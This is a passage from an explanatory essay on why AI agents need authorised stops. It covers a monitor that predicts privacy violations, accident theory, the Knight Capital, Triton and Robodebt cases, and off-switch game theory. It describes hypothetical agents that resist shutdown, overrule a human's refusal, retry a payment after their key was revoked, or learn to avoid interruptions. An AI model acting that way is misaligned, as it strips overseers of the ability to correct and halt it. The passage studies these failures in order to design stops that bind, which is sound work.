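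Dhodapkar and Pishori tried to predict such violations before they happen. They collected 357 runs of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks in a simulated environment. After each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. Twelve rules convert these records into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that reads sensitive data and then irreversibly sends something over the network reaches the violated level and cannot leave it.

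From 285 of the runs, they estimated the probability of moving from each level to each other level in a single step. This gives a table $\mathbf{P}$, and multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities for longer stretches:

$$\Pr(\text{violation within } h \text{ steps from level } i) = [\mathbf{P}^h]_{i,\,\text{violated}}$$

An agent at the mild level has a 13 percent chance of a violation on the next step, about 24 percent within two steps and 46 percent within five. In research and communication tasks, the chance within five steps from the mild level is 85 percent, while in system administration and debugging it stays below 5 percent whatever level the agent starts from.

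Their monitor looks up this probability after each proposed action and raises an alarm if it is above a set threshold. On the 72 runs they held back for testing, it caught 94.7 percent of violations (36 of 38), on average 3.7 steps before they occurred, and wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of safe runs (4 of 34). Because there were so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for detection is wide, from 83 to 99 percent. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 percent of safe runs. When Dhodapkar and Pishori also showed it the three most recent actions, it caught slightly more violations but raised more false alarms.

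The experiment doesn't show that following an agent's steps predicts violations any better than knowing what kind of task it has. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, compared with only 6 of the 157 technical runs. A crude rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task before it started, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). If the test set has the same mix of tasks and outcomes, as its construction implies, this rule would match the monitor's score exactly.

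The labels are also coarse. They depend on which tool the agent used but not on what it sent, so an agent that removes every name before emailing a summary gets the same label as one that leaks the whole file. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. It may also make the language-model judge look worse than it is, because approving a harmless email would count as a miss. Their check on a second model, Claude Haiku, used only 19 runs.

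The paper's most alarming finding is that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the design of the model, which has no state for a finished task, so a run can end only in a violation. Real agents finish their work and stop, as the paper acknowledges.

An agent that has an endless queue of tasks and isn't allowed to stop fits their model more closely than an ordinary agent does. At the critical level, they estimate a 7 percent chance of a violation at each step. If that rate stayed constant, the total risk would be about 30 percent over five steps and 97 percent over fifty. Real risks vary from step to step and are far lower for many tasks. But as long as the risk per step stays above some fixed minimum, however small, an agent that can't stop will eventually do harm.

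A warning 3.7 steps ahead is useful only if somebody can act on it. Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest responses such as blocking the action or pausing for human approval. Version A would keep retrying a blocked payment, as it did after the engineer revoked its key.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways that operators neither planned nor can easily see at the time. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that each event follows quickly from the one before, with little slack in which to intervene. Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called such accidents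 "normal" because they are built into the system, though he accepted that they might be rare.

Perrow saw no easy remedy, because extra safety devices add further interactions. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, but tightly coupled ones need strict procedures set from above, and he thought no organisation could do both at once. He concluded that society should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear power. Nautilus likens modern markets to a nuclear power plant. Perez applies Perrow's reasoning to AI agents, arguing that the law should treat their failures as normal and prepare for the stop itself to fail.

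Researchers at Berkeley replied that some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous and complicated systems for years with very few accidents. In a 1987 study of flight operations on aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described crews that manage the combination Perrow thought impossible, following the hierarchy in routine work and deferring to whoever has the most relevant experience when the pace rises. Even the most junior sailor on the deck has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations if they see a danger, without asking a superior first.

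Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and judged that Perrow's fitted it better. Although no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the high-reliability school, he found a series of close calls, some involving the safety measures themselves.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson and three colleagues argued that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system made entirely of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Version A is an extreme example because it settles every claim in its queue.

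The carrier evidence still helps us decide who should be able to halt an AI system, but the crews had an advantage because a pilot who is waved off can usually circle and try again. A mistaken stop wastes only some fuel and a few minutes. Perrow thought the most dangerous systems lacked this slack. A shop has far more of it, since a refund can wait for days, but the designer of version A gave it up for no benefit.

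## How does this differ from a bug or from malicious misuse?

In the Hong Kong case, a shop whose agent has paid £900 on a £90 order would find neither a bug nor a dishonest customer, though it would probably look for both, in that order. Engineers and policy scholars have categories for similar harms, but none depends on whether anyone was entitled to halt the system.

### Malfunction, insufficiency and attack

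Three international standards cover different ways a road vehicle's electronics can hurt people. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a brake controller that sends no signal because a chip failed or a programmer made a mistake. ISO 21448 covers functions that work as intended but aren't good enough for the situation, such as an emergency braking system that may miss a pedestrian in low sun even with a working camera and correct software. It also covers misuse that the designers could reasonably have foreseen, such as a driver relying on a feature to do more than it can. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on the vehicle's software and communications.

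By this logic, version A of the refund agent belongs in the ISO 21448 category, because it works as intended. But that category is too broad to show what needs fixing. A better camera might fix the braking system, but a better model wouldn't help version A, which has to pay regardless of what the model notices.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy have usually distinguished accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, from misuse, in which people use it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people using these categories tend to consider only the last step before the harm. They added structural risk, in which a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Harm can then follow even if nobody misuses the technology and it behaves as intended.

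Some dangers would remain much the same even if one person had behaved differently. The European railway system before the First World War is one example. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn defensive decisions into a world war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

Structural pressure can also remove an existing stop. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched that braking off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. The car had lost part of its ability to halt itself, but it still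 had an operator stop in the safety driver, who was entitled to brake and didn't do so in time.

The label affects who gets the blame. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent harm somewhere between accident and misuse. Another, Rohin Shah, points out that people do blame manufacturers for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. The label "structural", by contrast, suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That suggestion would be misleading for most systems without an authorised stop, because somebody approved the design.

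### A test with three questions

A test for mandatory-execution harm can borrow from both sets of distinctions and add the stop:

1. Would the harm remain if the code met its specification exactly?
2. Would it remain if everyone involved were well-meaning?
3. Would an authorised stop have reduced it?

A mandatory-execution harm is one that would have happened even with correct code and good intentions, but that an authorised stop would have prevented or reduced. If correct code would have prevented the harm, it was a bug, and if good intentions would have prevented it, it was misuse. Negligence doesn't count as misuse here, because well-meaning people can be careless. An authorised stop may have made no difference because the harm came all at once, or because halting was as dangerous as carrying on.

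It is easy to conclude too often that a stop would have helped, because with hindsight a perfect stop would have cut short almost any harm that lasted more than a moment. A fair assessment has to imagine a stop whose holder would have had the information and time to use it.

| Case | Remains if the code meets its specification? | Remains if everyone is well-meaning? | Would an authorised stop have reduced it? |
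|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent: the Hong Kong claim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knight Capital, 2012: a broker's software sends millions of unwanted orders | No | Yes | Yes |
| Triton, 2017: malware attacks a plant's safety controllers | Probably | No | Yes, and one did |
| Robodebt, 2015 to 2019: an Australian government scheme raises unlawful debts | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Only the invented case gets three clear yeses. Real incidents tend to have several causes, and the mixed answers help to separate them.

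### Knight Capital: a bug that nobody halted

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

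The trouble began in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. A counter had once stopped it when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg started without its counter and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the program sending them.

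The program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

This was a bug, since the right code on the eighth server would have prevented it. But the bug was a loop that no longer had a condition for ending, and the financial loss grew so large because nobody halted the loop from outside. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally didn't read messages of this type. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, which wasn't connected to the program sending the orders.

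Knight had no procedure for halting the program, and no guidance for its engineers on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The engineers tried to repair it while it was trading, and in one attempt removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Yet the firm knew how to build a stop, because one of its trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much.

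At the average rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. This figure is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight unwound its positions. Even so, although the faulty installation started the unwanted orders, most of the loss probably came from the missing stop.

### Triton: an attack on the stop itself

Many industrial plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that shuts the plant down safely in an emergency. In 2017 attackers broke into a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware called Triton on these controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute. An indictment against one of the institute's programmers, described in the Department of Justice's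 *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the malware was meant to make the safety system work unsafely while appearing normal. (An indictment is an accusation, and a court has to decide whether it is true.)

According to the FBI, the attackers' programming mistakes caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. The indictment describes two such shutdowns. Investigators then found the malware before anyone could use it to cause physical damage.

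This is a case of misuse, because there would have been no danger without the attackers. Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, fixed the vulnerability in a version released in June 2018. Whether the earlier version met its specification depends on whether that specification required it to withstand this kind of tampering.

The attackers targeted the plant's authorised stop. If they had succeeded, the emergency shutdown would no longer have worked, and the operators might have found this out only during an emergency. Version A has no stop, but anyone who reads its design can see that.

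Triton gives some support to the argument, also made about smart contracts, that an attacker can take control of a stop. But few people would want a petrochemical plant without an emergency shutdown. The FBI recommended protecting the controllers instead, by putting them on an isolated network, locking them in cabinets and sounding an alarm when someone turns the key that allows reprogramming.

### Robodebt: a scheme that ran on despite warnings

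Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments that people had supposedly received in error. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income evenly over a longer period. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Their income for the year was $26,000, or an average of $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Averaging made it look as if they had earned $1,000 in fortnights when they earned nothing, so they appeared to owe money for benefits they had been entitled to.

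By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the legal magazine LSJ. The trade-press report *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* (ifa) reports a total of $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The ministerial statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet) puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

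The department had many warnings about Robodebt. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the initial legal advice had been against the scheme, and that from 2016 a series of rulings by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging. Shorten was criticising his political opponents, but the royal commission into the scheme also criticised how the department had treated these rulings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public.

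No repair to the code would have helped, because the government had chosen averaging as its method, and averaging didn't comply with the law. Bad faith seems to account for much of the scheme's duration, though not for its start. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the commissioner's dismay at "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. Well-meaning officials might still have launched the scheme in their rush to find savings, but they would probably have ended it years earlier.

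The government could have stopped Robodebt on any day, and eventually did, so the scheme wasn't mandatory execution in the strict sense. But the people who had reason to stop it lacked the power to do so. Someone who received a notice could challenge their own debt, but winning didn't stop the notices to everyone else. The commissioner also found that none of the oversight bodies, including the Ombudsman and the information commissioner, had hindered the scheme. APRA notes that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, so an independent body with the power to suspend it could have spared people almost three years of averaged debts.

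The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One is that staff should not start or continue recovering a debt while it is under review or in dispute, unless the law expressly allows it. This would be an authorised stop with a holder (the person who disputes the debt), a condition and a result. Another recommendation is for a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It doesn't mention a power to suspend them, which seems a strange omission given that the scheme had continued despite so much criticism.

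### Severe harm from ordinary requests

The test is harder to apply to computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer much as a person would. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for cases in which these agents do serious damage even though the user's request is innocent and nobody is attacking them. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save", because more capable agents would probably make fewer of them. In one example, a user wants an account with limited access for remote login, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes every account easier to attack.

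The study began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of computer tasks. For each task, a language model proposed harms that might plausibly happen along the way and small wording changes that would make them more likely. Other models checked that each new request still had a safe interpretation and looked like something an ordinary user might ask. This produced 361 starting points.

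An agent then carried out the request on a test computer. If it did no harm, a model rewrote the request based on what had happened and tried again, up to ten times. For the two agents they tested most widely, the researchers counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in repeated runs. The table shows the share of starting points that led to a harmful run when OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrote the requests.

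| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus (a sample of 120 starting points) | 85.0% | 86.7% |

The automatic evaluator rated the harm as high or critical for about 9 to 15 percent of starting points, depending on the agent and the type of task. Three researchers checked a sample of the runs the evaluator had labelled harmful and agreed with 79.5 percent of those labels, so the figures in the table are probably somewhat too high. They also checked 50 runs it had labelled harmless and agreed with 98 percent of those labels.

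These rates don't show how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because Jones and colleagues searched for wordings that would cause trouble. Ten independent attempts with a 17 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 84 percent of the time, and the chance here was higher because each attempt built on the last. The wordings also worked on other agents. When the researchers tested 117 confirmed examples on seven agents that hadn't been used to find them (except that Operator had its own earlier search), between 35 and 54 percent caused harm in at least one of three runs.

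By design, everyone in this experiment means well. But it is hard to define what meeting the agent's specification exactly would involve. Jones and colleagues point out that a complete instruction would have to list every constraint the user cares about, which isn't feasible. Much of the specification is therefore whatever a sensible person would assume, which makes it hard to distinguish a bug from a gap in the specification.

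The study didn't compare agents with and without a permitted way to halt, so the effect of a stop is unknown. In the login example, the option to halt would probably have made little difference, because the agent treated the machine-wide change as part of its task and had no reason to stop. A scaffold that required human approval for any system-wide change would have caught the change, whatever the model had concluded.

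### Isn't a missing stop just another defect?

A missing stop is often a defect, and American product law distinguishes between kinds of defect. The kind affects both the remedy and who is responsible, so naming it is useful. A sceptic could still call it bad engineering if the refund agent should have been able to hold a claim and couldn't, but that description doesn't identify the kind of defect.

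The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of product liability law, says a product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe.

Suppose a company sells version A to a hundred shops. If one copy installs a corrupted update and pays every refund twice, the company can replace that copy. But if no copy can put a doubtful claim on hold, replacing copies would not help, and the company has to redesign the product.

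Legal responsibility also differs. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. For a design defect, the injured party usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, so the argument is about whoever decided that the agent didn't need a way to hold a claim. Versions B and C would be good evidence against the seller of version A. The maker of a ventilator that never pauses by itself would have a much better defence.

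The legal categories don't fit software perfectly. A programming error that appears in every copy departs from the intended design, like a manufacturing defect, but affects the whole product line, like a design defect. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies a single standard based on the safety people are entitled to expect. Neither Knight's trading program nor Robodebt was a product sold to the people it harmed.

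Perez argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, so what is missing may also be something outside the product. Knight's engineers could have disconnected their program without new hardware or code, but nobody had told them when they should.

The SEC treated this as a failing in its own right. It charged Knight with lacking adequate controls over how it installed code and over what happened when something went wrong. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a market access rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, its incident response plans.

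Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and made it stop quoting prices after a trade, but didn't ask whether its other systems needed something similar. The SEC criticised the firm for making only changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". When another program developed a different fault ten months later, Knight still had no procedure for halting it.

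## How much is the option to stop worth?

Knight Capital could calculate the cost of its missing stop after the event, but designers have to judge a stop's value in advance, when they don't know whether the next action will help or harm. They can use decision theory to estimate that value by comparing the system's expected results with and without the option to halt.

### The off-switch game

The standard model comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person, where $U$ is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows $U$. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it has only a probability distribution over $U$. It can do one of three things:

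- act at once, bypassing the person
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Acting at once has an expected value of $\mathbb{E}[U]$. A robot that chooses alone can take the better of acting and switching off, which gives $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. If the robot defers to a perfectly informed person, that person allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it otherwise, so the expected value is $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$.

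Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U, 0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average can't be lower than either option's:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Deferring is strictly better than choosing alone if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the robot is fairly sure the action is good, because the person will intervene only when it is bad. A robot that shares her aims therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

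Mandatory execution removes the second and third options. The gaps between the three quantities are therefore what the missing stops would have been worth.

### Three refund agents

Suppose the shop's agent faces a batch of doubtful claims, 70 percent of which are valid. Paying a valid claim is worth £100 to the shop because it keeps a customer, while paying an invalid one costs £400. Holding a claim is worth nothing, whether or not the claim is valid.

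| Design | Options | Expected value per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Pay | 0.7 × £100 − 0.3 × £400 = −£50 |
| Version B | Pay or hold | £0, by holding every claim |
| Version C, with a manager who knows which claims are valid | Pay, hold or ask | 0.7 × £100 = £70 |

The self-halt adds £50 per claim and the operator stop adds a further £70. Together they are worth £120, equal to version A's expected loss on invalid claims.

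The split of the £120 between the two stops depends on how much the agent can work out for itself. Version B has only the odds here, so it has to hold the valid claims along with the rest. If its model could perfectly distinguish the valid claims from the rest, Version B would earn £70 unaided and the manager would add nothing. In the Hong Kong case, the order record showed a price of £90, so a self-halt alone could have prevented the loss.

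In the game, $U$ is the value of carrying on relative to halting. For a ventilator, carrying on is nearly always much better, so $U$ is nearly always positive and an option to halt is worth very little. The same formula therefore supports both giving the shop a stop and leaving the ventilator without one.

### A manager who makes mistakes

Real managers approve some bad claims and refuse some good ones. Let the manager be wrong with probability $e$ in either direction. If the agent passes every claim to her, its expected value is:

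$$0.7 \times 100(1-e) - 0.3 \times 400e = 70 - 190e$$

This reaches zero when $e$ is about 0.37. A manager who is wrong more often than that does worse than version B, which holds everything. Above about 0.63, she also does worse than version A. A manager who tosses a coin gets −£25, halfway between paying every claim and paying none, because her answers don't depend on whether a claim is valid.

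Asking also takes up the manager's time and keeps the customer waiting. If this costs £$c$ per claim, asking beats holding only when $c$ is less than $70 - 190e$. With an error rate of 10 percent, it is worth paying up to £51 for her answer, but at 30 percent the limit is £13. (The game assumes that nothing happens while the robot waits, so it leaves out stop latency, the time during which harm continues before a stop takes full effect.)

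A single error rate may understate the manager's reliability, since people tend to take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by assuming that a person allows an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1+\exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If $\beta$ is £100, the manager approves 73 percent of valid claims but only about 2 percent of invalid ones, and asking her is worth £49. If she instead misjudged 27 percent of both valid and invalid claims, asking her would be worth only £19.

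Wrong refusals also do less harm than wrong approvals. If the manager never approved an invalid claim, the value of asking her couldn't fall below zero, however many valid ones she refused. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove more generally that an agent's expected value to the person is at least zero if three conditions hold. The person must be vigilant, meaning that she orders a halt whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, though she may also order one at other times. The agent must obey, and it must be "cautious", meaning that a halt never leaves people worse off on average than the neutral level. The last condition rules out an agent that avoids being stopped by making itself indispensable, as the refund agent did once the shop had let its refund staff go.

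### When the agent has no reason to ask

So far these are values to the shop, worked out from the true odds. Whether an agent chooses to ask depends on its own estimates. For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive its incentive to defer:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is the slope of that function, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers track the action's value closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

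If the robot is certain of $U$, the first term disappears, so the robot gains nothing by asking a person who never errs and loses by asking one who might. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of $U$ never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. In the paper's 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned only a single best estimate of someone's preferences also never deferred.

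Benavoli and colleagues treat not deferring as disabling the off switch, which is too strong an assumption for many real agents. Version C could pay an obvious claim without asking and still halt when the manager told it to.

An agent that doubts too much is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot achieves the most when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to ask but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

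A robot also has less incentive to let a person stop it if that person is unreliable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But even small errors can have the same effect if the robot is confident. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 40, while asking Alice first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are perfectly reliable. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent, Rob does better to book without asking.

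This looks odd at first, because free information should never make a rational decision-maker worse off. I. J. Good proved a theorem to that effect in 1967, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their own result to it. Neth points out that learning someone's answer is different from deferring to it. A robot that defers has to do what the person says. A robot that only learns her answer can still ignore it, and with a 2 percent error rate Rob would book whatever Alice said. (Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly, and Neth doubts that real AI systems would do either reliably.)

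A person who never makes mistakes may still know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the robot private information and finds that it sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, the refund agent might expect the manager to refuse a valid claim because it has read a courier's report of the lost parcel and she hasn't. Letting the two communicate can make the robot defer less if they can exchange only a limited amount of information.

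### When the agent's model is wrong

Suppose the refund agent believes that 99 percent of the doubtful claims are valid, when the true figure is still 70 percent. It also believes, correctly, that the manager is wrong 5 percent of the time. When she refuses a claim, the agent calculates an 84 percent chance that the claim is valid. The expected value of paying is then about £19, so an agent that is allowed to overrule her will pay.

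The agent therefore pays every claim and loses the shop £50 on each, as version A does, even though it can consult a manager and is trying to do what is best for the shop. If the manager's refusal had blocked the payment whatever the agent believed, the shop would have gained £60.50 per claim. Her stop is worth far more when it is binding than when the agent treats it as advice.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes a similar comparison using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the wider framework for robots that learn what people want by watching them. In Carey's game, a programming error gives the robot a reward function with the wrong sign 10 percent of the time. In half of those cases, the robot expects to gain 54 from an action worth −50 to the person, and it ignores her order to shut down. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2 to her, so no set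 of instructions can give her a positive expected value. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, she can get an expected value of 0.9.

Carey concludes that the theorems about deference are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify. The robot might still avoid situations in which the button works, and preventing that is a separate design problem.

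An agent with a binding stop must obey it even when the person is wrong to use it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a person gives imperfect orders, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better by working out what she wants than by always obeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her.

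These results reverse if the model leaves out something that matters to the person. The robot then obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a refund agent whose model did not include currency would find no reason for the manager to refuse the Hong Kong claims, so it would treat the refusals as errors.

Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey an initial run of orders (ten in their simulation), then test whether its model can account for them. If the model can't, the robot goes on obeying. Carey objects that some faulty models would pass this test. A robot that can't distinguish two different actions would wrongly conclude that it had predicted every order perfectly, even if one of those actions was shutting down. Milli and colleagues advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now.

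### Does deference end once the agent has learned enough?

A robot that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it has learned what it needs. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. The article *updated deference*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that the robot could refuse to be switched off, keep studying people until it has nothing more to learn, and then act on its conclusions. The off-switch game leaves out this option. If the robot can foresee it, it has a reason to resist being halted while it is still uncertain.

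Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide what to do.

Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, replied to the objection in an exchange with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, published in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot has the same reason to propose it and let people refuse. He added that the robot could become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. If its final model were only very slightly wrong, he argued, people would probably still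 be much better off than without the robot.

Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops asking when it expects gathering more evidence to do more harm than good, which can happen well before it is certain. He also expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write to settle on goals far from what they value. Even with a perfect rule, the robot still wouldn't let anyone stop it, though nobody would need to.

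According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's argument is convincing if the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers, but designers can't easily check for a possibility they haven't thought of. A shop that left currency off its claim form would probably have left it out of the agent's model too.

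## Can an agent be designed not to work against its own stop?

If an agent accepts a halt only because it is uncertain, it may resist once it becomes confident, even if its confidence is misplaced. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which the agent has some other reason not to interfere with its stop. Some change how the agent learns, and others change what it prefers.

### Learning from interruptions

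An agent can learn to avoid its stop without understanding what being switched off means. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to favour the actions that earn the most. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so it earns more reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going outside, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody meant to discourage it from fetching boxes.

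Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of as part of its task. The designer specifies a safe policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as standing still, and a function $I(h)$ that indicates whether the history so far, $h$, calls for an interruption (for example, because the operator has pressed a button). A number $\theta_t$ between 0 and 1 limits how reliably the interruption takes effect at step $t$. If the agent's ordinary policy is $\pi$, it chooses action $a$ with probability:

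$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

If the operator has pressed the button and $\theta_t$ is 0.9, the agent has a 90 percent chance of following the safe policy and a 10 percent chance of carrying on as usual.

The agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in the long run, so that it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. More exactly, for any $I$ and any safe policy, there must be some sequence of $\theta_t$ rising towards 1 under which the agent's ordinary policy still becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

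A small detail of an agent's learning rule can determine whether it meets this definition. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, keep a table of estimated values for each action in each state. After each step, both move the relevant estimate towards the reward received plus a discounted value for what comes next. For that next value, Q-learning uses the estimate for the best available action, while Sarsa uses the estimate for the action the agent actually took next, even if an interruption forced it.

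Orseau and Armstrong show the effect in an example with two states. In the first, the agent can take a steady job that pays 0.9 and leaves it where it is, or a better job that pays 1 and leads to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action that pays 0. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, taking the better job every time is worth 2 in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and taking the steady job every time is worth 1.8.

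Now suppose interruptions take effect on half of the agent's visits to the second state. Starting from the uninterrupted values, the two methods revise their estimates for the better job as follows:

- Q-learning still counts the best next action, worth 2, so its estimate stays at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.
- Sarsa counts the forced action half the time. That action pays 0 and is worth 1 in total, so the estimate falls to 1 + 0.5 × (½ × 2 + ½ × 1) = 1.75, and further as the lower values feed back into later updates.

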